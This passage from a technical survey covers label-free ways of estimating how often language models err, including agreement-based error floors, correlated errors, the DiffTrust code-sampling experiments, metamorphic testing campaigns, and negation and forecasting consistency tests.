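Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the agreement rates are 0.74 for the first and second classifiers, 0.66 for the first and third, and 0.62 for the second and third, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and e₁ is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% and 30% for the other two.

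The square root could also be −0.8, which would make e₁ 90%. Reversing the answer key leaves every agreement rate unchanged, so the method must also assume that each classifier is right more than half the time. For larger groups of classifiers, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same kind of product structure in the classifiers' covariance matrix.

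The independence assumption often fails, even for classifiers designed to work differently. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested classifiers from NELL, a system that learned to sort phrases into categories such as "river" or "fruit". One classifier looked at a phrase's spelling, and others looked at the adjectives, verbs or phrases near it. On average, two classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The formula for independent errors misestimated the error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the possible range.

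They then dropped the assumption, which left more unknowns than equations, so they chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. The average miss on NELL fell to 0.5 points. On a second task, which used brain scans to identify the passage of a novel that a person was reading, the average miss was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. A later paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical relations between categories, such as mutual exclusivity, so that the estimate also uses violations of those relations.

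### Samples from one model share their errors

Treating repeated samples from a language model as separate classifiers can hide its errors. If a model always wrongly answers "Sydney", every agreement rate is 1 and the formula gives an error rate of zero. The relaxed method also gives zero, because the solution with the least dependence is one in which the model makes no errors.

Once the question is fixed, the samples are independent random draws. The formula requires a stronger condition, that one sample being wrong doesn't make another sample on the same question more likely to be wrong. That condition fails here. If the first sample is wrong, the model probably gets that question wrong often, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too. Dawid and Skene's method requires independence given the true answer, which fails for the same reason.

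Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, 80% of them easy and 20% hard. It is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 20% of the time on the hard ones, so its error rate is 24%. Two samples agree on 79.2% of questions, and the formula then gives an error rate of 11.8%. The formula can never overestimate the error rate when both samples come from one model, because the left-hand side, 2a − 1, is now the average of (1 − 2e)² over the questions, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average. The result is therefore only another lower bound on the error rate, slightly higher than D/2, which is 10.4% here.

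Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analysed the same structure in courtrooms. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. But jurors in a trial hear the same witnesses. If ten jurors vote "not guilty" when the defendant is guilty, the evidence must be misleading, and the eleventh juror will probably vote the same way. Because the votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth, a larger jury only gets better at finding what the evidence suggests.

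If the evidence points to the truth in 90% of trials and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time, a single juror is right in 74% of trials and a majority of eleven in 89%. No jury of any size gets above 90%, and even a unanimous jury of a thousand is wrong in one trial in ten. For a language model, what it learned in training plays the role of the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Votes are independent only when everything the voters have in common is held fixed, but in some of those fixed circumstances most voters are wrong. With a language model, holding the question fixed makes the samples independent, but on some questions the model is wrong more than half the time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated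 how often GPT-4.1 would have a majority for a wrong answer on a set of difficult science questions if each vote were independent and as likely to be correct as the model is on average. In three of four sets of answers, the predicted rate was at most 0.6%, while the observed rates were between 42% and 60%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent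 to only about 2.6.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that models' errors are independent, because language models share training text, benchmarks and methods. Without that assumption, votes alone do not determine the models' error rates. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. They recommend estimating the shared errors from a small set of trusted examples before relying on the votes.

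## Execution experiments: comparing programs written for the same task

These checks are most clear-cut for programs, because a tester can run two programs on the same input and have a computer compare the outputs exactly. Two answers in English may mean the same thing in different words, so somebody has to judge whether they do. Valentin and colleagues, who proved that the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, built a tool called DiffTrust to try this comparison on real models.

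### How DiffTrust works

The experiment used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (426 tasks). Each task has an English description, a few test inputs and a reference program, which serves as the oracle. The 16 models came from six companies and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic released in May 2025. For each model and task, the procedure had four steps.

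1. The model writes ten programs from the description, at a temperature of 0.6.
2. DiffTrust makes 1,000 test inputs by randomly altering the benchmark's own inputs without changing their type. For example, it adds 10 to a number, deletes a character from a string or swaps two elements of a list.
3. For each input, it picks two of the ten programs at random, runs them and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs differ on any input, it flags the task.

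These steps don't use the reference program. Valentin and colleagues used it separately to measure the true error, which is how often a randomly picked program gives a different output from the reference on a random input.

Step 3 picks the same program twice in one case out of ten, and a program always agrees with itself. The measured disagreement is therefore about a tenth too low on average, which makes the error floor slightly too low but still valid.

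### How many errors it found

A task counts as faulty if at least one of the ten programs gives a wrong output on at least one input. Averaged over the models, DiffTrust flagged 66% of the faulty tasks on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP. On the tasks it did not flag, an average of 5% of outputs were still wrong on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks.

Valentin and colleagues varied the number of programs per task for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

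| Programs per task | Faulty tasks flagged, HumanEval | Faulty tasks flagged, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 58% | 64% |
| 10 | 70% | 72% |
| 25 | 83% | 77% |
| 50 | 82% | 81% |

The cost grows in proportion to the number of programs. For MBPP, it is about $9 with ten programs and $44 with fifty. Extra test inputs cost almost nothing but help less. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised detection from 66% to 72% on HumanEval and from 68% to 74% on MBPP, presumably because programs that share a misunderstanding give the same wrong output however many inputs the tester tries.

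Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 56% to 76% on HumanEval and from 54% to 81% on MBPP. The increase could come partly or wholly from new errors, rather than better detection of the same ones. A higher temperature can add occasional mistakes on tasks that the model usually gets right, and these are easy to catch because the other programs are correct.

DiffTrust can also rank models. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with a disagreement, and again by the share of tasks with an error. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. They concluded that disagreement can reliably replace an answer key for ranking models.

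That conclusion depends on counting tasks. If we instead rank the models by average disagreement and by average error, using the per-model figures that Valentin and colleagues published, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, had the third-lowest average disagreement on MBPP but the eleventh-lowest error. A model that repeats its mistakes has low disagreement, so ranking by disagreement overrates it.

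### The floor compared with the true error

The floor was a fifth of the measured error on MBPP (0.06 against 0.30) and about a quarter on HumanEval (0.03 against 0.11). The gap varies greatly from model to model, as these HumanEval results show.

| Model | Mean disagreement | Floor | Measured error | Faulty tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.214 | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.114 | 85% |
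| GPT-4o | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.093 | 70% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.063 | 30% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, makes many errors, but they differ from program to program, so the floor is almost half the true error. Claude 4 Opus makes fewer errors but repeats most of them across programs, so its true error is about 19 times the floor. Opus's mean error was 6.0% on unflagged tasks and 6.3% on all tasks, so passing the check barely changed the expected error. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest error of all 16 models on HumanEval and also the lowest detection rate, 28%.

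A tighter bound would not close the gap. When the most common output for an input is right, the error on that input equals the majority floor 1 − m, which is at most the disagreement D. Such inputs can contribute at most 0.12, the mean disagreement, to the average error on MBPP. At least 0.18 must come from inputs where the most common output is wrong. Since the error on any input is at most 1, these must make up at least 18% of all inputs. The same calculation gives at least 5% for HumanEval.

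### When two correct programs differ

Valentin and colleagues inferred from their theorem that their method raises no false alarms, but they did not measure this. Their benchmarks could not have revealed a false alarm, because two programs that give different outputs cannot both match a single reference program. However, the theorem assumes that each task has one correct behaviour, and they acknowledge that a task description may be ambiguous.

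*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a HumanEval task. The description asks for a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of integers and keeps the order of the rest. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program returns 1, 3, 5 because it deletes every number that occurs more than once. Another returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 because it keeps the first copy of each number. Both programs follow a reasonable reading of the description, so the difference between their outputs doesn't show how well the model writes code.

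To measure how much disagreement ambiguous descriptions cause, they rewrote each of the 164 HumanEval tasks in four such versions, and experts checked every version. Each model then wrote five programs per description. With the ambiguous descriptions, the share of program pairs with different test results rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. A tester who ignored the ambiguity would raise the estimate of GPT-4's minimum error rate from 7% to 14%, even though only the descriptions had changed.

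Some tasks have several correct outputs even when the description is clear. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on a method for improving generated code, reports that LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, accepts only one stored output for some problems with many valid answers. If two correct programs print different answers to such a problem, the benchmark marks at least one of them wrong.

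Realistic software tasks often leave more unspecified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up benchmark of changes to real software projects, found 141 tasks whose tests depended on behaviour, names or files that the instructions do not mention. It repaired 119 of them and discarded 22. *TestJack* (2026), using a different criterion, classifies the instructions of 29 out of 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, as underspecified. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task in which a solution passes only if a function returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. None of the 15 solutions the paper examined passed.

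These audits examined tests, not disagreement between samples, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for DiffTrust. They suggest that the rate would be higher on large projects than on short exercises. The flagged tasks are easy to check by hand because the comparison supplies an input on which two programs differ. If the description doesn't specify the correct output for that input, the alarm is false, but the tester has still found a gap in the description.

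ClarifyGPT uses disagreement between sampled programs to detect ambiguous descriptions. If the programs behave in more than one way, it asks the user a question about the difference. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, a program that rewrites the description. SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions in extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and the pass rate on the tasks it changed rose by about a third. Descriptions rewritten with one model also helped other models on average, which suggests that the original wording had caused part of the problem.

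SpecFix was designed to make the sampled programs agree with each other and reproduce the worked examples in the description. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval, aiming only for agreement raised the pass rate by 0.9%, aiming only to match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and aiming for both raised it by 6.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the examples, which are a small answer key.

### When an unclear description causes no disagreement

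Comparing programs does not always reveal an unclear task description, because the programs may all behave the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on MBPP, HumanEval and 182 LiveCodeBench problems that appeared after the models' training data ended. Making the descriptions vague, incomplete or contradictory increased disagreement among the programs 2.79-fold on average. But on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration, all ten programs behaved identically.

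Identical programs are a problem only if they are wrong, so Richter and Papadakis counted the tasks on which every program showed the same wrong behaviour. With the original descriptions, this happened on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench problems. With the altered MBPP descriptions, it happened on 23% to 55%.

A disagreement test can also miss many errors on harder problems. In their figures for GPT-4.1-mini, the model failed all ten attempts on about 62% of the original LiveCodeBench problems. On roughly half of those, the ten programs behaved identically, so DiffTrust would not have flagged them.

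Some of these cases are not clearly the model's fault. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returns the largest number, while the hidden tests require the largest integer. The task description supports the model's interpretation at least as well as the tests' requirement. Comparing against a reference program can therefore overstate the error rate, and some of the gap on MBPP between the floor and the error rate measured this way may come from the benchmark.

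Other cases are plainly model errors. Jia and colleagues describe a task that asks the program to remove "repeating" connections from a network, and its worked example shows that every copy should be removed. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for the task, and all of them kept the first copy and so failed that example.

Asking several models may not help either. *FCP* (2026) describes nine short coding tasks, each with a deliberate conflict in its instructions. Three of Anthropic's models resolved every conflict the same way, and in eight of the nine tasks their programs behaved identically on everything tested. Yet the models' summaries mentioned the conflict in 25 of 30 cases across ten tasks. Asking a model whether a description is unclear can thus find problems that comparing its programs misses, but it produces many false alarms. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, only about half of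 the descriptions that models labeled ambiguous were actually ambiguous.

### Using agreement to decide which programs to keep

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses a measure close to agreement. The method groups sampled programs by behaviour and returns one from the largest group only if that group's share of the samples exceeds a threshold. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to under 2%, but the method returned nothing for some tasks. The remaining errors came from misread task descriptions.

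Richter and Papadakis found far more of these errors. On their altered LiveCodeBench descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs behaved identically on 53% of problems, and on about 32% of all problems they were both identical and wrong. Even if a rule accepted a program only when all ten matched, about 60% of the programs it accepted would have been wrong. The test inputs may explain part of the difference. Richter and Papadakis compared programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, and when they switched to model-generated inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of identical wrong programs on these problems roughly halved. A safe threshold therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the model.

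They also simulated a tool that keeps asking questions until the programs agree. GPT-4.1-mini worked from the ambiguous MBPP descriptions, and a second language model that knew the intended behaviour played the user. The pass rate rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% the model reached with the original descriptions. The share of tasks on which all ten programs had the same wrong behaviour also rose, from 23% to 49%, because every task ended in agreement but the agreed behaviour was right on only about half of them. The questions concerned only the differences between the programs, so they could not correct a mistake that all of them shared.

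### Why the results don't carry over to free text

Valentin and colleagues note that earlier methods often leave the comparison of free-text answers to a language model or a similarity score. Such a judge can raise a false alarm by treating "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" as different answers, or miss a violation by treating two different claims as equivalent. A floor for free text therefore has to allow for the judge's mistakes as well as for ambiguous questions. Essays and summaries have no single correct version, so they have no floor.

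The detection rates of 66% and 69% are a poor guide to how well consistency checks work on factual questions, even those with short answers. A program is in effect a set of answers to every possible input, so DiffTrust can compare programs on 1,000 inputs without querying the model again. Two programs that agree on ordinary lists may still differ on an empty one. The answer "Sydney" gives the tester only one point of comparison, and getting more means asking the model further questions, each of which may rely on an invalid relation.

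## Test campaigns: metamorphic relations on language tasks

Most answers from language models are text that a tester cannot run, as they could run code. Researchers have still run hundreds of thousands of metamorphic tests on language tasks. These campaigns show how well a violation indicates an error when rewriting the question and comparing the answers are both inexact.

Cho and colleagues found no paper from before 2018 that applied metamorphic relations to natural language. In 2020, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method that arranges tests in a grid of linguistic abilities by test types. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output, and its directional expectation tests change the input in ways that should shift the output in a known direction. CheckList exposed basic failures in commercial language software. In *Bidirectional Empowerment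 of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count 70 studies that have since used metamorphic testing on language models or on systems built around them.

### How a campaign runs

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe a tool that automates such campaigns. One of their examples tests GPT-4o.

1. The tester picks a task, a source input and a relation. Here the task is to answer a question from a short passage. The passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. The relation is that extra spaces must not change the answer.
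2. LLMORPH makes the follow-up input by inserting spaces at random.
3. It sends both versions to the model with the same instructions, which are to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it doesn't contain the answer.
4. It compares the outputs. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
5. It reports a violation, because the two answers should be the same.

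The passage describes where glaciers form but not which landforms they create, so "unknown" is the right answer. Because glaciers do carve cirques, someone who checked the answers against a geology book would have marked the wrong one as correct. The metamorphic relation can be checked without judging which answer is correct.

Step 4 is easy when the task allows only a few fixed answers. For free text, LLMORPH uses a small language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Two answers count as the same if they score above 0.8 and as different if they score below 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 therefore violates both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer.

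### When the answer has to change

Suppose a passage says that Charles II was the son of Charles I, and the tester asks how Charles II is related to Charles I. The right answer is "son", and if the tester swaps the two names in the question, the answer must become "father". A model that answers "son" both times has made an error, and the tester can report it without knowing which man was the father. The same test works for any relationship that runs in one direction only.

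Only relations that require the answer to change can catch a model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. Such a model never violates a relation that requires the answer to stay the same, which is the most common kind among the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected.

The second most common kind of relation requires only that the answer change. This is looser than requiring a specific new answer, such as "father" in place of "son", and easier to get wrong. For example, a relation might require the verdict on a film review to change when an adjective is replaced with its opposite. But if "a long, dull film" becomes "a short, dull film", the review is still negative, so a model that calls both versions negative is right, though it fails the test.

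Some relations are based on convention. One requires a sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a text is, to become stronger when the nouns and adjectives are put in capitals. Many readers would agree with this, but a score can be correct without satisfying the relation.

### What 560,000 tests found

To build their catalogue, Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and reviewed 1,024 papers. Only 44 of these stated their relations explicitly. The 191 relations cover 24 tasks, from translation to plagiarism detection. The researchers implemented 36 of them and tested three models: a GPT-4 version from November 2023, Meta's Llama 3 and Hermes 2, an open model. They drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset for each of four tasks:

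- answering questions from a passage
- natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither
- rating sentiment
- relation extraction, which means naming the relationship between two people or things in a text

The 561,267 tests produced violations 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, followed by Llama 3 with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

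| Change to the source input | Required output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (ask again) | same | 10% |
| Change capitalisation | same | 10% |
| Paraphrase | same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | same | 19% |
| Replace words with antonyms | different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | different | 39% |
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation | reversed | 80% |

When the tester repeated the same input unchanged, the outputs still failed to match in 10% of tests. These violations must come from random variation in the model's answers or from faults in the comparison. Changing the capitalisation produced no more violations than repeating the input, and paraphrasing raised the rate by about seven percentage points. These differences are rough because the mix of tasks varies between rows, but reporting only the total violation rate makes models look more sensitive to wording than they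 are.

A very low violation rate can mean the relation is nearly impossible to violate. For example, if a first sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the first cannot contradict the third. This relation had a violation rate of about 0%, but a model satisfies it by giving any verdict other than "contradiction", even a wrong one.

Cho and colleagues also checked each answer to a source input against the dataset's answer key.

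| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the metamorphic relation exposed a problem in 27% of those. Applying many relations to the same question gives a tester more chances to catch the error. The answer key was also doubtful in places. In relation extraction, a text often supports several correct answers, but the researchers kept one at random as the key. By that key, the models were wrong 87% of the time. In the other three tasks, a single test caught between about an eighth and a quarter of the wrong source answers.

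The researchers' claim that the 11% are faults that labels miss is true only because they applied the labels to the source input alone. A valid paraphrase has the same right answer as the original, so a tester with a key could have marked the follow-up answers too. Some of the 11% are also false alarms. The advantage of the relations is that they work on inputs that have no answer key.

Correlation studies address the separate issue of whether the model's original answer to a particular question is more likely to be wrong when there is a violation on that question.

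### Where false alarms come from

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand, taking three at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They give the sample size as both 937 and 967. Three of the researchers divided the sample and judged whether each violation showed a real error. About 62% did. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language software had reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%.

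The sample gives rare and common violations equal weight, so the 62% may not hold for all roughly 99,000 violations in the campaign. It also contains few cases of any one relation. The researchers recommend three relations for their high violation rates and few false alarms: inserting a word, swapping two entities in a one-way relation, and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals. The last two apply to one task each, so the hand check covered at most nine violations of each.

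**The transformation** caused the most false alarms. It can change too much, as when a tool that imitates spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, or too little when the relation requires a different answer. In an example from *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the change looks harmless. From "My car has four wheels", a model correctly concluded that the speaker owns a car. After a tool replaced "car" with the broader word "vehicle", the model answered "unknown", which was also correct because a four-wheeled vehicle might be a quad bike.

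Comparing outputs was the next problem. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score treated "unknown" and a longer statement with the same meaning as different answers. Natural language inference had no false alarms of this kind, since the model chooses from three fixed verdicts, which can be compared word for word.

**Ambiguous language** can make two different answers both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, and David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". Such ambiguity accounted for 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

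### Filtering them out

Repeating each test and keeping only the violations that recur removes chance differences but not faulty transformations, because a garbled question is still garbled the next time. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating tests nine more times. The violation appeared in at least six of the ten runs for 62% of them, and in all ten for 28%. Of the false alarms caused by the transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. Keeping only the violations that appear in every run would therefore discard most of the real errors and keep almost half of these false alarms. The filter does work for "unknown" answers in question answering, where no false alarm recurred in all ten runs.

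It helps to choose tasks with fixed answers and transformations that a simple rule can perform, such as adding spaces. LLMORPH can also attach conditions to a relation and discard tests that don't meet them. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking violations by the relation's track record and the similarity score, so that people check the most likely errors first. Any such filter risks discarding real errors. The researchers set the similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the real errors in a trial sample, accepting the loss of the other quarter.

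Zhou and colleagues edit logical formulas rather than English sentences. They start from reasoning problems already written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". Their program rewrites a formula with a law that preserves its meaning, then translates the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two formulas are logically equivalent, so only the translation can introduce an error. A hand check of a sample suggested that few of the reported violations were false alarms. But the method works only for questions that can be written as formulas, which excludes most of what people ask a language model.

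A tester setting an error floor can accept some false alarms and lower the floor to allow for them, as the proofs showed. But when the goal is a list of faults to fix, somebody has to spend time on every false alarm.

### Newer models

The three models in the LLMORPH study are old, and newer models are much better. Zhou and colleagues tested six models that they call state of the art on 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems. They still found "non-trivial" inconsistency, especially when the rewriting changed a problem's symbols or conclusion. Since the hand check suggested few false alarms, bad translations probably don't explain most of the inconsistency. Showing the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning only partly reduced the violations.

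In one case, the premises included a rule that all social media applications have chat features or video features. The model correctly answered "unknown" when asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. When the program rewrote the rule in an equivalent form, the model answered "no".

Other tasks give different results. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on judging whether a change to a program's structure had preserved its behaviour. Adding comments, unused fields and similar clutter to the code barely changed their performance. Several difficult cases stayed difficult after these additions, as one would expect if a model has a consistent blind spot.

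### Retrieval, dialogue and agents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation to connect a language model to their own documents. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. The documents change over time, so an answer key soon goes out of date. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, test such systems by changing the documents while keeping the question the same. Reformatting an irrelevant document must not change the answer. Updating a fact must update the answer, and if the evidence is removed, the system must say that it doesn't know. If two documents contradict each other, the system should point out the conflict.

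They ran more than 28,000 altered versions on five datasets and found violations in 4.9% to 10.2% of them. They altered either the stored documents or the passages the search program had already found, and the two methods exposed largely different faults. When they checked the verdicts against known answers, the relations had F1 scores between 0.927 and 1.000. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed errors. The best score from RAGAS, a set of metrics in which a language model grades the answers, was 0.570.

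Part of this accuracy probably comes from the type of relation. A tester who changes a refund period in a document from 30 days to 14 knows that the new answer should be 14 days. The relation therefore gives the tester an answer key for the follow-up question, which a paraphrase never does.

*RAG-TESTER* (2026) uses a language model to judge each answer instead of checking relations. It reported 21,633 failures in 72,000 tests of retrieval systems, but the judge's precision was 80.6%, so about one reported failure in five was a false alarm. This label-free method therefore needs a human check, as relations do.

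In a conversation, the tester can also alter the earlier turns. Zheng and colleagues describe Mortar, a tool that shuffles, removes or duplicates rounds of a dialogue. Some of these changes alter the context that a later question depends on, but if a change preserves that context, the answer should stay the same. Sensei simulates a user talking to a chatbot and checks metamorphic relations across the whole conversation.

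Agents are systems in which a model takes actions, such as booking a flight on a website. Two agents may take different steps to the same booking, so comparing their text would raise many false alarms. ReliabilityBench instead compares the final state, such as whether the same booking exists at the end. A computer can check a booking record, which restores some of the exactness of comparing programs. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so AgentAssay allows the verdict "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. Zheng and colleagues consider this work fragmented, and most studies still test single questions and isolated answers.

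### What to do about a violation

A programmer can trace a failed test of an ordinary program to a line of code, but a language model's violation may come from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can edit the one responsible. The remaining options, according to Terragni, are to rewrite the instructions, block or filter certain outputs, or train the model further on cases like the one that failed.

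Systems with several parts can be repaired in more ways. Kim and colleagues tried three repairs on the faults they found: retrieving more passages, using a stronger model to write the answer, and having a language model reorder the retrieved passages by relevance. Together these resolved 43.1% of the faults. The share was between 47.3% and 63.0% on four collections of financial documents, but only 10.2% on the fifth dataset, RepLiQA.

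Violations can also help people choose which inputs to label when labels are scarce. Cho and colleagues propose having people write the correct answers for inputs that violate a relation. These inputs make a useful set of difficult cases, but they are a biased sample, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

Terragni advises teams to begin with five to ten relations that suit their system, and to rerun the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. A rise in the violation rate is a warning even if some violations are false alarms. If the team reuses the same follow-up inputs, faulty transformations affect both versions, so their effects on the change in the rate partly cancel out. Faulty comparisons of outputs may not cancel out, because a new model that writes longer answers can get lower similarity scores without making more errors.

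## Logic tests: negation, implication and the rules of probability

A paraphrase test uses two wordings of the same question. A logic test uses different questions whose answers constrain each other, so a model can fail it even if rewording a question never changes its answer.

### Negation

Early language models often ignored the word "not". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested models that fill in a missing word, including Google's BERT. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On one set of about 20,000 facts, models had the same first choice for a sentence and its negation in 45% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Kassner and Schütze suspected that training texts contain too few negated sentences. When they trained BERT on labelled true and false statements about a small artificial world,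 it classified new statements perfectly, so it could learn negation.

Current models write fluent negative sentences but still fail some simple tests of negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a right answer to the second question. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Few people would ask such a question, and a model may treat the "not" as a slip, but "Madrid" is still a wrong answer to the question as written.

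A model that names the same city both times is wrong exactly once, so the lower bound on errors for negation pairs applies. In these cases, the wrong answer was always the one to the negated question. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Using these violations to decide which original answers to distrust would therefore flag many that the model knew well.

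Yoon and colleagues traced the failures to how models compute negated answers. The word "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens an answer the model favours from the same category, such as "Paris". If the model holds the original answer strongly, the weakening is not enough to suppress it. If the favoured answer is also the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models contain components that handle negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts. Disabling the modules responsible greatly improved accuracy on negated questions. A model can therefore fail a negation test even when it contains the information needed to pass.

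A model's accuracy can also depend on the form of the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on questions with the same content, depending on whether the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not". The same paper describes an audit of ethical decisions by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. A tester who negates every question in the same way may measure only how a model handles that construction.

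### When nobody can judge the answers

Fluri and colleagues chose tasks in which people find it hard to grade a single answer: evaluating chess positions, forecasting, and making legal decisions. The chess engine they tested, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). On 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after playing its own recommended move, it lowered that chance to 0%.

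These failures became rarer as the engine got stronger, but slowly. With eight times as much search per position, the number fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the engine more inconsistent, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. For strong systems, testers may have to search for violations this way.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then asked again with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This is a violation if we accept that an additional crime should never help a suspect.

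Forecasts produced far more violations. Besides negation and paraphrase, Fluri and colleagues tested whether forecasts move in the only possible direction over time. For example, the predicted 100-metre world record shouldn't be slower for 2036 than for 2032. They also tested Bayes' rule. If A has a 40% chance, and B has a 50% chance if A happens, the chance of both is 20%. Multiplying the chance of B by the chance of A given B must give the same 20%. The table shows the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

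| Model | Negation | Paraphrase | Direction over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 31% | 42% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 13% | 16% | 59% |
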